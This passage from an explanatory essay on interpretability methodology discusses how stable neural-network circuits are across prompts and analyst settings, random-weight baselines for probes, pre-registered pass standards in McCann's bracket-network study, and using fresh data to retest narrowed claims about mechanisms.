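Makou and colleagues give a reason to worry less about circuits that look different, because a network may contain several routes that do the same job. They used a copying task in which the model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. They made four versions with words from different frequency ranges, from rarer to more common, and a fifth with a mix. They extracted 75 circuits by running each version on five Pythia models, with three repetitions.

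Circuits found with rare words were larger than those found with common words and contained different edges. When Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other versions of the task, the edges that had seemed specialised helped there too, which is evidence against a special mechanism for rare words. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99% of their performance. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement found the same pattern.

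They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed in six of them that the rules used different components, and ran the same analysis, which found the difference. The tests on the copying task could still have missed an advantage smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and did not cover specialisation within a single component.

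If the same were true of Mahale's circuits, the 7,561 statements might just be different descriptions of one mechanism. Mahale tested this using the measures of behaviour from Makou and colleagues' study, since circuits that did the same thing should succeed and fail on the same sentences. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on a given sentence 60% of the time, but this was barely better than chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

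This shows that the circuits aren't interchangeable, but it's weaker evidence that they represent different working mechanisms. The smallest circuits were right only about 51% of the time, and we shouldn't expect two circuits that can barely do a task to agree on it. The most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time, so their low kappa mostly reflects different mistakes on the remaining 5%. Circuits that share a mechanism could still make different mistakes if the analyst removed different supporting parts from each.

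In the three largest models, Makou and colleagues' search method produced circuits that kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while a method related to the ones Mahale used kept only 2% to 15% at the same circuit size. The two studies also used different tasks and models, and Mahale varied the analyst's settings while Makou and colleagues varied the words. Their results are compatible because circuits that work well may share a mechanism even though many published settings produce circuits that don't work well.

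Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much circuits change when only the prompts change. Across three models and three standard tasks, they measured the overlap between two circuits as the share of all their edges that appear in both. The average overlap was 56% when they resampled the original prompts at random, allowing repeats, 79% with newly generated datasets, and 80% with paraphrased prompts.

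Old prompts gave less stable circuits than new ones, which may be because resampling with repeats leaves out about 37% of the prompts each time and so works like having a smaller dataset. The paraphrasing average also leaves out one of the three tasks, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should have an average overlap of at least 80% under resampling to be called stable, and their own average is well below that.

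The average overlap in Mahale's study was 14%, which suggests that the analyst's settings matter more than the choice of prompts. Some of that difference comes from circuit size, since a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit can't overlap by more than 0.1%. But changing the settings also had a large effect in Méloux and colleagues' experiments. In one model, a circuit found with one combination of settings overlapped with the typical circuit for the same task by only 9%.

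### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for the number of places they tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar check for AI, in which researchers repeat their analysis of a trained network on one with random weights. If they find an equally good explanation there, they haven't shown that the trained network learned anything.

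The paper tests this with probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a property from a network's internal activity. At every layer, probes trained on BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than guessing. But they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still responds differently to different words, so a probe can learn which responses go with positive reviews. The results still support the claim that a probe can find sentiment in BERT's activity, but they don't show that BERT's training put it there.

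Some results pass the check. BERT's middle layers beat the random networks on parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. In Pythia-160M, another language model, probes could partly predict where a named place is on the map before the network had done any processing, but its final layers still did significantly better than random ones.

Narrowing a claim may even make an explanation less certain. The paper gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either contains 1. If researchers only observe the network working normally, they can explain its behaviour perfectly by saying that the output comes from A, from B, or from both. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the explanations using only A and only B are equally simple.

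If they then force A to 0 while the input is 1, the network still outputs 1, so A can't be solely responsible for the output. Doing the same to B shows that B isn't solely responsible either, which leaves only the explanation with both components. A researcher who narrowed the claim to "A explains the network's normal behaviour" would drop these tests and pass the rest. The narrower claim would be true, but the same claim about B would also be true.

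### Four standards set in advance

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) explains a network of about 104,000 parameters that reads strings made from three kinds of bracket. At each position, the network outputs the type of bracket, the nesting depth and whether the string is still valid. McCann set four numerical standards before the analysis so that a claim that missed one could not be "silently re-scoped to a weaker form".

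| Standard | What it compares | Required | Result | Could it have failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The network's outputs and the correct ones | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | Yes, and it did |
| Weights | The network's weights and the explanation's | Below 0.001 | 0 | No |
| Causes | Predicted and measured effects of changing a component | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | No |
| Importance | Predicted and measured harm from removing a component | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | No |

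The behaviour score missed its standard by a factor of 1.74. Chance can't explain the miss, because McCann used ten million samples and puts the sampling error well under 5% of the score. Most of the error came from nesting depth, which scored 0.000363, compared with 0.000122 for validity and 0.0000375 for bracket type. If McCann had dropped depth, as the evaluator dropped family E, the other two would have averaged 0.00008 and passed. McCann instead reports the miss and explains where it came from.

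The standards were less effective at protecting the tests themselves. The original plan was to use the slope of the network's error at its current state to predict the effect of changing a component. The correlation between these predictions and the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 in five networks, far below the required 0.99. McCann switched to a method that adds up the slopes along the path from the original state to the changed one. This sum is the total change in error, so the new prediction equals the measurement apart from rounding error.

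McCann also changed the explanation. The original plan was to write a program by hand and compare it with the network, but the software for this wasn't available, and McCann thought such a program would reflect its author's ideas more than the network's workings. McCann instead used the network itself, lightly simplified and with its parts labeled, so the difference in weights was bound to be zero.

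McCann says that the three passes are trivial and are no evidence that the explanation is right. Even the behaviour standard mainly tests whether the network does its task well, because it compares the outputs with the correct answers. Yet the abstract describes the findings as validated through a pre-registered framework with four standards and mentions neither the miss nor the trivial passes. McCann also calls a change in the training method the only deviation from the original plan, although the paper also reports replacing the prediction method and the explanation, and using a tenth of the planned samples.

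Setting the standards in advance made the failures easy to see. Readers know that the first prediction method failed and by how much, which is useful to anyone else thinking of using it. But a researcher who fixes the pass mark can still change what the test measures, and if that makes the test impossible to fail, it weakens the test more than lowering the pass mark would.

McCann got more informative results from four other networks with the same design, which were trained separately but given the same input and output weights as the original. Predictions based on the original network could fail on these networks, and many did. Three of the four met the behaviour standard, but all four missed the standard for weights by a wide margin. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was only 0.52 to 0.69.

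These failures led to a new claim, that separately trained networks store similar information along different internal directions, like maps of one town drawn at different angles. McCann tested it with a tool that learns to break one network's activity into simpler features. The tool worked badly on other networks, but after a suitable rotation it worked almost as well on them as on the original. McCann then found a similar pattern in nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70M, a language model with about 70 million parameters.

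This revision added a condition, "after a rotation", but it also made a prediction about other networks, which mostly held up. The original claim still failed, because the weights did not meet the standard set for them even after an extensive search for the best match. The rotation also leaves much unexplained. In the Pythia networks, it raised the average correlation between matching features from nearly zero to between 0.25 and 0.44.

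Other researchers have fixed more of the test in advance. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of how language models make sign errors in mathematics, the researchers locked a document for each model before computing any results on that model's held-out data. Each document specified six predictions, a pass mark for each, the data and layers to use, and how to calculate the direction along which to push the model's activity. They tested each prediction once on the held-out data and reported the misses. Under these rules, a researcher could still develop a better method after a failure, but would need new data to claim a pass with it.

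*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) tested how well AI models could use written explanations of neurons to predict when those neurons would be active. Two open models did no better with the real material than with a shuffled version. The researchers changed how they presented the task and tested the change under a rule they had written beforehand. The change didn't help, and they drew no conclusion about that type of model in general.

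### Fresh data for claims about mechanisms

Interpretability researchers have little reason to publish a narrowed claim without retesting it. They can often generate 10,000 new prompts in minutes, enough to bring the standard error of a circuit's accuracy down to half a percentage point or less, whereas a drug company may wait years to find out whether a subgroup result holds up. But new prompts are fresh data only for claims that depend on the choice of prompts.

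| Claim | Fresh test | A test that wouldn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit does the task on this template | New prompts from the template | Resampling the old prompts |
| The circuit does the task in general | New templates and word choices | New names in the same template |
| The circuit handles only rare words | The same circuit on common words | More rare words |
| The result doesn't depend on the analyst | Other defensible settings | New prompts with the same settings |
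| Networks trained this way learn the mechanism | Networks trained from new random starting points | More prompts for the same network |
| Language models in general use the mechanism | Other families of models | More copies of the same model |

In Mahale's study, each combination of settings ran with five random seeds, which determined the prompts. Comparing only runs with the same seed lowered the rate of disagreement by about 0.1 percentage points, so nearly all the disagreement came from choices other than the seed. An analyst who retested a circuit on new prompts with the old settings could therefore easily confirm a claim that another analyst, using different settings, would contradict.

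In McCann's study, each new seed produces a separately trained network, which provides fresh data for a much broader claim than one about the original network. The explanation could have been perfect for the original network and still failed on the others, so those failures show only that it can't simply be applied to other networks with the same design.

Claims that a mechanism is specialised need a test outside the range where it supposedly works. Makou and colleagues would have learned little from testing their rare-word circuits on more rare words, because the circuits would have worked there whether or not they were specialised. The heart failure trial that enrolled only Black patients had the same limitation. Researchers can add the missing test far more easily for a circuit than for a drug.

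To test an explanation on new networks, researchers can train dozens of small ones or use the several published copies of the Pythia models, which were trained from different starting points. Training a second copy of a leading commercial model to check an explanation would be extremely expensive, and outside researchers usually can't see inside the first copy. For those models, researchers may have to limit their claims to one network.

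Because retests are easy to run, researchers can also keep trying, which raises the chance of a false pass even on fresh data. With 10,000 prompts, they can use a much stricter threshold, so luck needn't be a serious problem. It's harder to correct for a change of metric or prediction method, because a larger sample only gives a more precise measurement of the wrong thing.

Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160M, with most settings unchanged and written criteria for success and failure. None of it had been run when the paper came out in August 2026. The replication will provide fresh data on whether circuits also depend heavily on the analyst's settings in a model other than GPT-2 small. It won't show whether this holds for other tasks, because it uses indirect object identification again.
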